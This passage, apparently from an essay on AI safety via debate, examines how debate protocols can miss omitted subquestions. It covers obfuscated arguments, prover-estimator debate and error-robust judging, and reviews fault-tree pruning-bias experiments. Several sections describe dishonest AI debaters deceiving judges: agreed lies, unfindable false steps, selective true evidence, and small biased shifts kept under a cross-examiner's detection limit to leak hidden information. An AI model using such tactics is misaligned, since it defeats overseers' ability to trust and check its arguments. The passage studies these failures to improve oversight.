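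Finally, the judge has to recognise that the point matters. According to a commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, somebody must be able to describe the flaw in simple terms, and the judge must also be able to see that the description fits the case. The judge of the update may understand that updates can corrupt old records but be unable to tell whether this one does. The judge may also hold a false belief that no argument will change. Vojtěch Kovařík, in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, says he wouldn't know whether to bet on debate giving the right answer if someone in the Middle Ages had asked whether the Earth goes round the Sun.

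Some illustrative numbers show how these requirements combine. Suppose the rules allow attacks on the decomposition, and the opponent knows the missing question with probability 0.8. If it knows the question, it raises it with probability 0.9, and if it raises it, the judge believes it with probability 0.7. The chance that the debate exposes the omission is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \approx 0.50.$$

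So debate exposes about half of the omissions, though no single step fails more than 30% of the time. A perfect judge would raise that share to 72%, a perfectly informed opponent to 63%, and an opponent that always spoke up to 56%. If the rules allowed attacks only on the listed subclaims, debate would expose none of the omissions.

In the example of the update, there was an even chance of damage to old records when the three listed answers were right. If a debate takes place and no objection succeeds, the chance that the records are safe rises to

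$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.50} \approx 0.67,$$

assuming that the opponent never wins with a false objection. The overseer has learned something, but she is still a long way from the certainty that the three correct answers seemed to give her.

### When neither side gains by speaking

In the illustration, an opponent that knows about the missing question raises it 90% of the time. This figure could be far lower if the answer to that question counts against both sides. Suppose the overseer asks which of two versions of the update to release, and both versions corrupt old records. A debater that mentions the records damages its own answer as much as its rival's. The two will argue about speed and security, the judge will pick the better version on those grounds, and customers will lose data whichever she picks.

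In the original game, a debater that knows about the records could open with "release neither", but it couldn't switch to that answer later without losing. Irving and colleagues also want the judge to reward a debater that admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified, so "we can't tell until somebody tests the old records" could win too. An experimenter who assigns the sides removes both options. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives each debater a statement to defend and forbids the debater to concede or abandon it.

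A narrowly worded question can have the same effect. Another commenter on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by AI safety researcher Abram Demski, imagines asking how much a policy would improve some measure $Y$. An honest debater could win with an accurate figure even if the policy would do unacceptable harm to something else, unless the game rewards debaters for challenging the question. If the overseer asks "did the update pass these three checks?", the answer is yes, and old records are irrelevant. She has to ask the debaters the main question and let them argue about the list of checks.

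Changes to the scoring can also discourage a debater from speaking. Kovařík describes a debater that has noticed a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's proposal. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will mention the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but not if the rules punish both sides for an inconclusive debate. Kovařík therefore argues that the payoffs should be strictly zero-sum, since any shared reward gives the debaters a reason not to criticize each other. Irving et al. similarly worry that if a developer rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies.

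### Two copies with the same blind spot

Irving and colleagues recommend using the same trained model for both debaters, because a much stronger debater might tell lies its opponent can't refute. Using copies also helps a great deal against deliberate omissions. If the proposer has information that the update corrupts old records and leaves it out, its opponent has the same information. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations from earlier turns, which would make intentional lies easy to discover, though perhaps still hard to refute.

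A copy of the model may not help expose an unintentional omission. If nothing in the model's training led it to connect this kind of update with old records, neither debater will mention them, however strongly the game rewards doing so. The 0.8 in the illustration could then mean that for one omission in five, no copy can produce the missing question. In that case, running more debates between copies would never expose more than 80% of omissions, even with a perfect judge.

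The judge may also take the silence as reassurance. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest and to accept any claim on which both agree. If a debate ends early because neither side has objections left, she should also assume that there are no obvious objections she would have accepted. So if two copies both overlook the old records, she has a reason to trust the incomplete list. With the figures above, she would put the chance that the records are safe at 67%, although she has learned nothing from the debate and the chance is still 50%. Barnes and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that what the judge does when both debaters are wrong doesn't affect which strategy is optimal, but they hadn't worked out how it would affect the training of real systems.

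Using two different models instead of two copies of one would make it more likely that one of them could name the missing question. But debaters with different beliefs can favour the same bad outcome for opposite reasons, which copies would rarely do. In the discussion under his essay, Kovařík gives the example of two people who disagree about whether something is chocolate or poison. The one who thinks it is chocolate wants to eat it, and his enemy, who thinks it is poison, is happy to let him.

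### Demski's defeaters

Most of the argument so far assumes that the judge lacks information. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski is more concerned with a judge who makes mistakes. He imagines a person who uses AI advice to choose a travelling salesman's route and approves any route the AI calls "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking the distances. He hopes people can correct such errors once someone explains them well enough.

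Demski begins with a hypothesis from Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, that whenever an outcome violates a person's values, it is possible to explain to her how. Demski calls an explanation that overturns a proposal a defeater. For example, "The update corrupts old records" is a defeater for the argument that the update is safe because it passed three checks. But a system trained only to produce defeaters would also learn to talk the judge out of good proposals. Demski therefore assumes that bad defeaters have defeaters too, and that this holds at every level, so someone can always explain to the judge what is wrong with a bad argument.

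In his version of the game, one side makes a proposal and the two then take turns responding. The judge assesses each new statement as if nobody will refute it. A debater gains 1 point for a statement that seems to defeat the previous one, and its opponent loses 2. Conceding scores 0. In his example, a person finds $100 and asks what to do with it. The first AI system suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. The second then concedes, and each side finishes on −1. The objection and the reply each raise something the previous speaker had left out, and the judge needed the reply to see that the objection wasn't decisive.

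The penalty is larger than the reward because Demski wants a beaten debater to concede. Suppose a debater has no honest reply left but can think of a false one that will convince the judge. Let $p$ be the chance that the debate stops immediately afterwards, and assume that otherwise the opponent refutes the lie. With a penalty of $c$ points, the lie earns on average

$$1 - c(1 - p).$$

If $c$ is 1, this equals $p$, so lying is always slightly better for the debater than conceding. If $c$ is 2, it equals $2p - 1$, which is negative whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

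### Who gets the last word

Rohin Shah doubted that the game needed this scoring. He pointed out that a losing debater in ordinary zero-sum debate will keep arguing but won't necessarily win. If false replies run out before the debate ends, the honest side eventually makes a point that has no convincing answer, and honesty is the only stable strategy. Demski worried that they might not run out. Whoever spoke last would then win, so a debater facing certain defeat would do better to keep producing convincing rebuttals for an even chance of having the last word.

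Shah replied that if every argument, even an honest one, has a convincing defeater, no scoring rule can make the game work, because the players would see only that every statement can be answered, which doesn't distinguish honest play from dishonest play. He also showed that Demski's scoring could make matters worse. A debater that gives an honest defeater gains 1 point but loses 2 if the other side answers with a convincing falsehood, so it should speak only if it thinks the chance of such an answer is below 50%. Suppose the opponent of the software update knows about the old records and expects the proposer to have a 60% chance of explaining them away. Raising the point would earn it $1 - 2 \times 0.6 = -0.2$ on average, so it would concede and the question would go unasked. In a zero-sum game it would raise the point, because conceding means losing anyway.

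Demski accepted most of this. He added a note to his essay saying that he had not given much of an argument for his scoring, and that its benefit depended on odd assumptions under which debate looked doomed anyway. Shah conceded a different point. He had claimed that Demski's assumption about defeaters implied weak factored cognition, the hypothesis that every correct answer has a tree of subquestions a person could check. Demski countered with the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. Even if the true answer is fish, no argument could establish it. Shah agreed that he had been using "correct" to mean that an answer has a justification with no defeaters, which isn't the same as being true.

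After the exchange, Demski still suspected that a clever enough adversary could find a convincing objection to anything, and hoped only that false objections would be harder to find during training. He said that spelling this out had somewhat reduced his confidence in debate. An honest opponent's point about old records helps with missing questions only if it still convinces the judge after the replies. Irving and colleagues suggest measuring this by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements. If the judge is still siding with whoever spoke last when the debate ends, the method isn't working.

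### Claims that something is missing

An opponent can also claim that a question is missing when the list is adequate. No list of subquestions about a real software update covers everything, so "you haven't considered everything" is always true and easy to say. Kovařík notes that a critic who wins whenever the judge thinks it has found a flaw has too large an advantage, because many things look like flaws but aren't.

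If a dishonest opponent says "this corrupts old records" in every debate, the judge is back where she started, hearing the same words whether the update preserves the records or not. Suppose that half of all updates have a serious omission, that the debate exposes half of these, and that in the other half of the updates an opponent persuades the judge of a problem that doesn't exist 20% of the time. When an objection succeeds, there is then a 72% chance that it is genuine:

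$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.504}{0.5 \times 0.504 + 0.5 \times 0.2} \approx 0.72.$$

If false objections also succeed half the time, the figure falls to about 50%. The judge would make about as many mistakes as if she approved every update without a debate.

The main protection is the proposer's right to reply. An objection rests on its own sufficiency claim, that the new fact is enough to overturn the answer, and the proposer can attack that claim, as Bali's advocate did by mentioning the expedited passport service. A proposer could also answer the point about old records by showing that the update converts them first. The reply matters most when the judge is weak. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained models using an AI judge. When the judge was deliberately weakened, the second debater easily swayed it, and a rebuttal from the first debater partly compensated.

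Limiting how many objections can decide the debate also helps. Under the rule that one flaw is enough, an opponent that could try five independent bluffs, each with a 20% chance of success, would win 67% of the time. Barnes and colleagues give each debater 250 characters for all its objections in a round. The other side can concede an objection, which then becomes part of its argument, or challenge it. The debate moves on to one challenged objection, and whoever wins that dispute wins the whole debate. A debater that invents a problem with old records may therefore have to defend it to the end. That deters a debater with a good chance of winning honestly, but one that expects to lose has little reason to hold back. Irving et al. point out that Go players who are behind take similar risks, since only winning counts. They suggest letting the judge award a graded score, which would give a losing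 debater more to lose by bluffing.

A stricter judge could ignore any objection that doesn't name the missing question, give its answer and explain why the answer changes the verdict. This would rule out complaints that could be made about any list of subquestions. But an honest opponent can't always be so specific. Demski gives the example of a debater who argues that 2 + 2 = 4 by breaking the sum into smaller ones, and an opponent who argues separately that it is 5. Asked which step of the first argument is wrong, the opponent says that it doesn't know, but that its own argument shows there must be a mistake somewhere. This opponent is lying. An honest one might say the same about an update that it has good reason to distrust but can't yet find a flaw in, and a judge who insists on specifics would dismiss both objections.

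## Theory: how debate can still leave the gap hidden

If a judge dismisses every objection that doesn't name a specific fault, dishonest debaters can exploit this by building arguments whose faults are hard to locate.

### A false step that nobody can find

In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater defends a false answer with so many plausible steps that neither side can find the false step, even if both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a large number $x$ that is the product of two large primes. The Miller-Rabin test can quickly show that $x$ is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find them, and the security of RSA encryption depends on that.

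The dishonest debater claims that $x$ is prime. It divides the numbers that might be factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can only guess which one to dispute. The dishonest debater then divides that range into smaller ones. If each division makes ten ranges, three rounds of division lead to 1,000 possible final ranges. If only one of them contains a factor, the honest debater will find it by guessing about once in 1,000 debates.

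The judge can check that the ranges cover every possible factor, so the sufficiency claim is true. The main answer is wrong because one of the listed answers is wrong, so an auditor with unlimited time could expose the argument about $x$ by checking every range. When a subquestion is missing, by contrast, the listed answers are right and the sufficiency claim is false.

Prime numbers are a special case, but formal logic offers a more general recipe. To defend a false claim $F$, a debater picks an unrelated statement $A$ that neither side can settle, and asserts both $A$ and "$A$ implies $F$". These two do imply $F$. Since $F$ is false, exactly one of them must be false, but nobody knows which. The debater then defends $A$ with a second unsettled statement $B$, by asserting

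$$B \Rightarrow A \quad \text{and} \quad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A,$$

and defends "$A$ implies $F$" in the same way with a third statement $C$. It now has four assertions, exactly one of which is false. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent and each has an even chance of being true, each assertion has a 25% chance of being the false one. Another round of splitting makes it one in eight.

It isn't clear how often a debater could do this in ordinary language. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after people had produced such arguments in her team's debates. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), she wrote that her recipe plausibly fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured.

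The two problems can look the same to an honest opponent that is sure something is wrong but can't name it. Suppose it has learned from thousands of past updates to recognise the kind that fails, and this update is of that kind. It may not know whether one of the three checks gave a wrong answer or a fourth check is missing. The search is harder in a large tree, because each split has its own sufficiency claim. A tree with three levels of splits and ten subclaims per split has $1 + 10 + 100 = 111$ sufficiency claims and 1,000 final answers. The opponent may have no idea where to look, and the judge hears the same vague complaint whether an answer is wrong or a subquestion is missing.

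Barnes hopes for a protocol that would show whether the debaters would easily find a flaw if there were one. If they would, their failure to find one is good evidence for the argument. For a missing subquestion, the protocol would have to show whether these debaters would notice if the list of subquestions were incomplete. That depends on what they know about software as well as on how the argument is laid out.

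A more direct remedy is to make the debater write out its entire argument in steps that a person can check. The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoids obfuscation this way. For software, the debater would have to supply documentation that already answers every plausible criticism. Requiring the full argument gives up much of the efficiency that makes debate attractive.

### Prover-estimator debate

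Prover-estimator debate lets the opponent make use of its doubt without finding the fault. One AI system, the prover, proposes the subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them. In the version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026, a debate goes like this:

1. The prover answers the main question yes or no, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small initial reward, which is larger on average the more probable the estimator considers its answer.
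2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and a rule fixed in advance turns it into a verdict on the claim. If the verdicts would come out true more often, or less often, than the estimator's earlier probability implied, the estimator has contradicted itself. The prover gains in proportion to the gap if it named the right direction, and loses by the same amount if it named the wrong one.
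5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement settles the claim they have reached. The prover's reward depends on the gap between this answer and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise each round, so an estimator that misjudges a true claim at the start will lose more later, when it contradicts either itself or the human.

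The four logical assertions show how this helps against obfuscation. The estimator knows that $F$ is false, so it can say that exactly one assertion is false and give each a 75% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either. If it picks one and says that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four:

$$0.75 \times 0.25 - 0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.$$

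The prover has nothing to gain on average from the false argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, some estimator can protect itself this way with only moderately more computation, but they don't show that training will find that estimator. Their bound on the estimator's computation also grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a list, so the lists have to be short.

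An honest prover must be able to win as well, and for that its argument has to be stable. If each subclaim's answer has at most a probability $\delta$ of being changed, the probability that the conclusion changes must be no more than

$$\rho \, \delta$$

for some modest number $\rho$. When a conclusion needs three checks to come out right, $\rho$ is 3. When it needs 100 steps to be right, $\rho$ is 100. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Out of twelve studies, eight support the drug, and the majority disappears if two of those turn out to be flawed. In the worst case exactly two are always flawed, which gives each a 25% chance of being one of them, so $\rho$ is 4.

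If the prover knows only unstable arguments for a true claim, the protocol rejects the claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol can't separate true claims from false ones when the arguments are unstable. Barnes was impressed by the theory but didn't think it solved her original examples. She thought the difficulty had always been distinguishing long honest arguments from long dishonest ones, since an overseer can already stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

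### The estimator can't dispute the list

Suppose the prover claims the software update is safe and lists the three checks, all of which the update passes. The fixed rule counts the update as safe if it passes all three. But the update corrupts old records, and the estimator assigns probability 1 to this. With one split and $\rho = 3$, the protocol multiplies the initial reward by 1/9, the consistency reward by 1/3 and the final reward by 1. The estimator has three obvious ways to respond.

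| What the estimator does | Probability it gives that the update is safe | Probability it gives each check | Prover's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything honestly | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Ignores the old records | 1 | 1 | 1/9 |
| Casts doubt on the checks | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The honest estimator loses because the rule turns three passed checks into "safe", which contradicts its first answer. If it lowers its probabilities for the checks to avoid the contradiction, it still loses, because the human finds that the check in the last round was fine. Spreading its doubt over the subclaims protected it against an obfuscated argument because one of them was false, but here they are all true. Its best option is to call the update safe, and the prover then gets 1/9, the same as for a correct answer.

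Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't discuss such a case, but these figures follow from their reward rule. Their definitions assume that if the subclaims have correct answers, the rule produces the correct answer to the parent claim. They use this assumption to prove that a dishonest prover can't profit. The assumption is reasonable for a formal computation, but when the claim is that an update is safe, it means assuming that the list of subclaims is sufficient. The estimator can therefore contest only the probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that their protocol lacks the exchange of arguments and counterarguments in the 2018 debate game. In that game, the opponent could mention the old records.

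The June 2025 version of the protocol left the judge slightly more room. As Brown-Cohen and Irving describe it, the judge decides in each round whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its previous one. A judge who happened to think of old records could see that an unsafe update might pass all three checks, but one who hadn't would see a contradiction, and the estimator has no turn to explain.

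A designer could require every list to include the subclaim "these checks are sufficient". The estimator could then honestly give that subclaim a low probability and remain consistent. But the prover could choose that subclaim for the next round and say the probability was too low. If the human eventually judged the list sufficient, the estimator would lose. The estimator would therefore do best by predicting the human's judgment, so this repair works only for gaps the human would recognise when asked about the list.

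Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train very small language models, with one to eight billion parameters, using a version of prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The estimators' probabilities didn't reliably improve, and the provers' average reward stayed near or below zero. In a sample debate, the prover's first subclaim didn't represent the main claim, and the next wasn't directly related to the first. The training didn't directly reward the prover for choosing subclaims that would settle the question. Guan and Hou didn't measure obfuscation, and they don't think their result refutes the theory. Because the models were so weak, the result may be little evidence of what more capable models would do.

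### Allowing for mistakes by the judge

All these protocols rely on a human's answer at some point. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a newer protocol with worst-case rather than average-case guarantees. It also proves that no protocol can do better on a given problem without further assumptions about the structure of the human judgements. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements.

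Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the prover-estimator essay, asked what would happen if people always judged negative-sounding claims improbable and positive-sounding ones probable. He thought the prover could exploit this bias by wording its subclaims to catch the estimator either disagreeing with the human or being inconsistent. Geoffrey Irving replied that such a bias could make the underlying procedure unsafe even if people carried it out in full. Debate is a shortcut through a huge tree of human judgements, and if the complete tree gives the wrong answer, an accurate shortcut does too.

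Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, had already suggested how to shift part of this burden to the protocol. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. One debater argues that a statement is true. Its opponent may select up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions and, whenever the debate puts one of them to the human, replace the answer with any other.

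With 1,000 equally weighted questions and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the argument has to hold up when any ten answers are rewritten. An argument that needs all five of its answers fails if one is rewritten. If the first debater can instead rely on a majority of 21 separate answers, its argument holds up, because 11 still support it after ten are rewritten. With unlimited computing power, the debater can win exactly when it has an argument this robust. Irving is less sure what happens when the debaters' computing power is limited.

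The opponent can't write down its decision for every possible question, so Irving proposes saving a copy of it, called Cliff, near the start of the debate. The debaters can ask Cliff whether it would reject a question, then reset it before asking about another. They also test Cliff on a random sample of questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. Cliff's task is difficult because it must work out which questions will matter when it has barely seen the debate.

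Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how anyone could choose $\varepsilon$ when many of the important questions have no known right answers to compare people's answers with. Irving replied that a larger and more expert team with more time can sometimes give better answers, and that comparing these with ordinary judges' answers gives some idea of the error rate. Otherwise, Irving suggested, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol starts to prevent useful work and then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this second option "isn't amazing". It sets $\varepsilon$ by how much caution still allows useful work, which may be less caution than the judges' error rate requires.

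The first option can also go wrong because comparing judges with experts won't reveal a blind spot they share, such as one about old records. If judges are wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions and the experts catch only ten of the errors, the measured error rate is 1%, but the true rate is 3%.

Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. He imagined a debate about one computer program, with the human replaced by an oracle that knows whether any given program will eventually stop. The questions relevant to that program are a tiny fraction of those the oracle could answer, so the opponent could rewrite them all. Similarly, if only eight of the 1,000 questions concern the update, an opponent with ten rewrites can change all eight and defeat even a true claim that the update is safe. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of $\varepsilon$.

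Irving himself raises the problem of which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. One choice is the questions people normally receive. If people are wrong on 10,000 of a million such questions, the error rate is only 1%, but trained debaters might learn to ask mainly about those 10,000. The other choice is the questions that trained debaters ask. Researchers can observe these questions, but they can't assume that people are wrong on only 1% of them. In both cases the error limit is still an assumption.

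Irving's proposal concerns wrong answers, and it appears to cover an omission only if somebody asks the human whether the list is sufficient. If nobody asks and repeated tests make the three listed answers robust to rewriting, the debater arguing for release wins even when the update corrupts old records.

Once somebody asks "are these checks sufficient?", a mistaken yes is an ordinary human error, and the opponent can rewrite it as no. But the opponent can also rewrite a correct yes, so the debater defending a good list needs many separate answers that support its sufficiency. If the majority answer to 21 versions of the question settles the matter, ten rewrites can't overturn a good list, or a bad one that people wrongly approve all 21 times because they have never thought of old records. Those 21 mistakes are 2.1% of the questions, more than the assumed limit, so Irving's guarantee no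 longer applies.

### Accurate claims chosen for another purpose

A debater can also be selective about what it includes without causing a wrong verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debater that has to show that a bridge is unsafe. It could win with true evidence chosen to point towards neglected maintenance. The judge would reach the right verdict about the bridge but also form an opinion about who is to blame, which nobody asked the debaters to discuss.

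In Holland and colleagues' model, a debater has a task objective, such as winning, and may also have a latent objective, meaning some other effect it wants its messages to have. If it must win with at least a certain probability, it can choose whichever strategy best serves its latent objective among all those that meet this requirement. One such effect, which they measure, is how much the debate record reveals about a hidden variable that the judge doesn't need to know to reach a verdict.

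Correct answers can reveal more than the question asked for. Suppose a program has to find any one marked entry in a list, and it picks entries at random until it finds one. It returns an entry from the second half of the list 75% of the time if three quarters of the marked entries are there, but only 25% of the time if one quarter are. Every answer is correct, but it also gives anyone who sees it some evidence about which half has most of the marked entries. A program that could choose where to look first could send such a signal deliberately.

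Holland and colleagues then study doubly-efficient debate, in which a prover reports a probability for each step of a long computation and a cross-examiner can stop the debate if a report looks inaccurate. They consider a prover that adds a small amount $\Delta$ to every report if the hidden variable has one value and subtracts it if it has the other. If $\Delta$ is below $1/(16d)$, where $d$ sets how accurate the reports must be, an honest cross-examiner will rarely have grounds to object. The smallest value of $d$ they allow is 150, so the limit is at most about 0.04 percentage points. If the full computation would accept the claim two thirds of the time, a prover that stays below the limit wins between 65% and 68% of debates.

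Each shift reveals very little, but the information adds up. For steps whose outcomes are not close to certain, the amount revealed after $T$ rounds grows at least in proportion to

$$\Delta^2 T$$

until the record gives away a substantial share of what there is to know. Twice as many rounds reveal about twice as much, and shifts twice as large reveal about four times as much. Holland and colleagues give the rate as $\Delta T$ in their discussion, but their theorem has the square. The trade-off for the prover is that larger shifts reveal more but give the cross-examiner more reason to object, so the prover becomes more likely to lose.

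To reduce the problem, Holland and colleagues let the cross-examiner challenge a persistent drift as well as a single bad report. The judge compares the prover's last $W$ reports with independent estimates and averages the differences. Random errors tend to cancel, while shifts in a constant direction remain. If $\Delta$ is at least $1/(d\sqrt{W})$, the biased prover wins no more than one debate in 150, whereas an unbiased prover with a true claim still wins at least 60%. Detecting a shift of $1/(16d)$ takes a window of 256 rounds, and detecting a shift half that size takes 1,024. Longer windows require more work from the judge. The proof covers only shifts in a constant direction. A prover that varied the direction in a prearranged pattern might keep its average shift close to zero.

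Holland and colleagues count how much extra information the judge receives, so none of this measures missing subquestions, which harm her through what she doesn't receive. They study something closer to a slanted decomposition, since the debater selects accurate material to suit its own purpose. They mention another possible measure, how close the judge's beliefs come to the ones the debater wants her to have, but they don't analyse it. Leaving out a question could also bring her beliefs closer to those. For example, a debater that wanted the judge to blame the maintenance crew could avoid asking whether the bridge's steel was defective from the start, and still win with its other evidence that the bridge is unsafe.

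## Experiments on people: incomplete lists that look complete

Many of the arguments so far depend on how well a person notices that a list is incomplete. Psychologists began measuring this in the 1970s, for reasons unrelated to AI. Engineers who assess the safety of a reactor often draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with a failure at the top and branches into its possible causes. A fault tree is a decomposition, and somebody has to decide which branches to draw. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge a tree with missing branches.

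### A car that won't start

They chose a failure that most people know, a car that won't start and delays its driver by at least a minute. The full tree had six named branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each listed specific causes, such as lights left on. A seventh branch was labeled "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of every 100 such delays came from each branch.

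Two more groups saw pruned trees, each with three of the six named branches removed. They weren't told which ones. But every group was told that the categories shown probably didn't cover all possibilities, which was why the tree included "all other problems". Participants could therefore put any problem missing from the list in that category.

The estimate for "all other problems" measures how much someone doubts the sufficiency claim. A person who puts 10 there believes that the named branches account for 90% of the failures. Removing a branch from the diagram doesn't stop cars failing for that reason, so "all other problems" should gain whatever share the removed branches had. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, gave these averages for college students and professional mechanics, rounded to whole percentages:

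| Cause | Students, full tree (93 people) | Students, first pruned tree (29) | Students, second pruned tree (26) | Mechanics, full tree (13) | Mechanics, first pruned tree (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 | removed | 41 | 48 |
| Starting system | 20 | removed | 36 | 11 | removed |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 | removed | 10 | 23 |
| Ignition system | 14 | removed | 34 | 25 | removed |
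| Other engine problems | 8 | 12 | removed | 5 | 7 |
| Mischief | 5 | removed | 7 | 3 | removed |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 | 23 | 6 | 22 |
| *What "all other problems" should have been* | | *47* | *61* | | *44* |

With the first pruned tree, the students' figure for "all other problems" should have risen from 8% to 47%, but it rose only to 14%. They gave most of the pruned branches' share to the branches they could still see, an error called pruning bias. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%. With the second pruned tree, they gave "all other problems" 23% instead of 61%.

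A student who never thought about the missing branches and scaled up the remaining figures until they added to 100 would put 13% in "all other problems" on the first pruned tree and 17% on the second. The real students did hardly better than this on the first tree and only somewhat better on the second.

The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, put 22% in "all other problems" when they should have put 44%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people, but they did a little better than that suggests. They moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while students who saw the same tree moved 16%. With so few mechanics, chance could explain some of the difference.

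The "correct" figures come from the people who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that people's estimates depend heavily on which branches the tree includes, but it doesn't show whose estimates were closest to the truth. In a second study, which replicated the result, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures from all causes together to be less likely. This may be the more serious error for a safety reviewer, because an omission could make the whole system look safer as well as draw her attention to the wrong parts of it.

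Slovic and colleagues list engineering failures that involved similar omissions. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, the cables controlling several safety systems ran close together, and one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. The designers of the DC-10 airliner hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Testing each system separately probably wouldn't have revealed either problem.

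### One branch shown as two

Fischhoff and his colleagues also varied how much detail the tree gave and how it grouped the causes. People gave a branch about the same share whether the tree spelled out its specific causes or only named the branch.

People judged the same set of problems to cause about 30% more failures when it appeared as two branches than when it appeared as one. The ignition branch, for example, listed a faulty coil, a faulty distributor, defective spark plugs and defective wiring. In one version the researchers split these into two branches, with the coil and the plugs under "ignition system" and the distributor and the wiring under "distribution system". They also merged branches, such as the starting and ignition systems.

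This decomposition is slanted, but both trees contain the same causes, so a reviewer who checked every entry would find no errors or omissions. If people assign 14% to the ignition system when it is one branch, a 30% increase takes it to about 18%, and the other branches lose the difference because the total must be 100%. Someone who wanted a manufacturer to spend more on ignition systems could argue for it just by redrawing the chart.

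It can also happen by accident. Slovic and colleagues point out that these effects aren't widely known, so people may manipulate their own perceptions through casual decisions about how to organise what they know. The overseer who asked three questions about the cost of a transit design and one about its usefulness may have skewed her own view this way. The 30% figure applies to splitting one branch into two, though, and splitting a topic into five might not have a proportionally larger effect.

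### Why the missing causes don't come to mind

Pruning bias might reflect sensible trust in whoever drew the tree. If that person was competent, people can reasonably assume that the tree includes the main causes, and so give a low figure for "all other problems". Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation, which they call credibility, against two others.

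One explanation was availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. People may not think of spark plugs unless they see the words "ignition system". The other was ambiguity about where a cause belongs. Someone might think of a corroded cable and count it under the battery, although the tree's designer had put it under a branch that is now missing. She hasn't forgotten the cause, but she still adds it to the battery branch instead of "all other problems".

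Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but Russo and Kolzow could not trace any of the underestimate to credibility. Separately, they observed which causes people could generate and how they sorted causes into categories. They concluded that biased availability was a broad threat to estimates of likelihood, and that ambiguity worsened the problem whenever the designer couldn't remove it.

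If people overlooked missing branches because they trusted the list's author, warning an overseer about the author might be enough to correct the error. If the missing causes just didn't come to mind, distrust helps only when it leads the overseer to think of particular things that might be missing. But a cover story is a mild way to change how much people trust a list, and participants who knew that the author would profit from their mistake might have searched harder.

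The availability explanation suggests a simple remedy, which is to make people search for more causes before they estimate. Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988), in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, tried this with professional managers and found that it reduced the error.

It may not work for everyone. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports four experiments comparing people who knew more and less about a subject. Those who knew more were more accurate and less biased, which is consistent with the mechanics' figures, but they still didn't adjust fully for missing branches. In the second experiment, people who had generated fewer causes gave "all other problems" a higher share than people who had generated more. Thinking of many causes felt difficult, and participants seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that few were left to find. In the last two experiments,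 people with little knowledge relied on how easily causes came to mind, while people with more knowledge relied on the causes themselves.

This could explain why the exercise helped the managers, who presumably knew their business well. But overseers need decomposition most for questions outside their own expertise. Suppose someone asks the overseer of the software update for ten more ways it could fail. She might think of two, struggle to find a third and conclude that her list is nearly complete. It might be better to ask her for only two, or to ask an engineer who knows how the company stores its data.

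### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general account of such errors. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves, so two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. Each description $A$ has some support $s(A)$, meaning the strength of the evidence a person sees for it. When exactly one of $A$ and $B$ must be true, the judged probability of $A$ is

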